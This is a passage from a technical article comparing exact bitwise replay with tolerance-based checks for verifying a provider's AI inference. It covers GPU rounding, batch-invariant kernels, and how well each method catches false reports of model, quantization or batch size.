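Cankaya tested his method only on NVIDIA GPUs, but he expects it to transfer to other manufacturers' hardware. Researchers have worked out the rounding rules of AMD's matrix units. Yang and colleagues wrote two programs, one for NVIDIA code and one for AMD code, that can prove that two compiled kernels return identical bits. These programs could help a verifier replace a provider's kernel with an equivalent one, though they can miss some matching pairs.

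### False reports

A provider could lie about its set-up, but if it ran a smaller model, it would have to find a permitted set-up in which the correct model produces the same bits as the smaller one. This is practically impossible for a long response.

Lies about the batch size are harder to catch. Cankaya's work is meant to help governments verify agreements limiting AI development, and one of his concerns is a provider that hides extra requests in its batches. Exact replay reveals this only when the true and reported batch sizes give different bits, and sometimes they give the same ones. Batch-invariant kernels give the same bits at every batch size, so replay can never detect the extra requests. This doesn't matter to a client who cares only about the answer, but an inspector might prefer that the provider use ordinary kernels.

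Approximate comparison on another type of GPU is much weaker for this purpose. Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100 and divided the difference caused by each false report by the difference between the GPUs alone:

| False report | Difference relative to hardware noise, prompt processing |
|---|---|
| Quantization method | 26.7 |
| Attention software (average of both directions) | 10.5 |
| Batch size | 1.08 |
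| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 |

A value near 1 means that the verifier can't distinguish the lie from ordinary hardware differences.

A provider can also manipulate the output while keeping a truthful record. When two tokens nearly tie, it can try several batch sizes, keep the run that produced the token it wants, and report that batch size correctly. If eight set-ups give different bits and each independently has an even chance of producing either token, the chance that at least one produces the desired token is $1 - 2^{-8}$, or 99.6%. The provider still has less freedom than under a tolerance, because it can only choose between results that an honest run could produce. Fixing the kernels and their constants in advance removes this choice too.

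### Exact matching or a tolerance

The main advantage of exact matching is that it works in BF16. Tolerance checks are less reliable there because honest errors can be as large as the changes that alter a model's answer, and switching to FP32 could cut a server's speed by half or more. Detent's overhead is much smaller, at 4 to 17%, and a provider that only keeps records for a simulator has almost no overhead.

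| | Tolerance | Exact match, controlled kernels | Exact match, ordinary kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's hardware | Any calibrated GPU | The provider's type of GPU, or any IEEE-compliant one with RepOps | The provider's type of GPU, or a slow simulator |
| Verifier's work per reply | One pass | One pass with Detent | Token-by-token replay |
| Honest results at risk | Those from new devices or unusual inputs | Those with an unrecorded change of set-up | The same, and those from kernels that don't repeat |
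| Numerical changes a cheat can make | Any within the tolerance | None | A choice among permitted set-ups |

Exact matching is harder to extend to a new GPU. A tolerance may need only new calibration runs, but a simulator needs new models of the GPU's tensor cores, special functions and kernels. The verifier also needs the weights and any custom kernels, which many companies keep secret. Song's cryptographic proofs avoid sharing these with the verifier, but require far more computation from the provider.

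A failed exact match also doesn't show what went wrong. Changing a driver and substituting a cheaper model can both alter the hash completely. Before taking a provider's deposit, a verifier would probably want to compare the numbers themselves, which requires a tolerance for deciding whether rounding could explain the difference.
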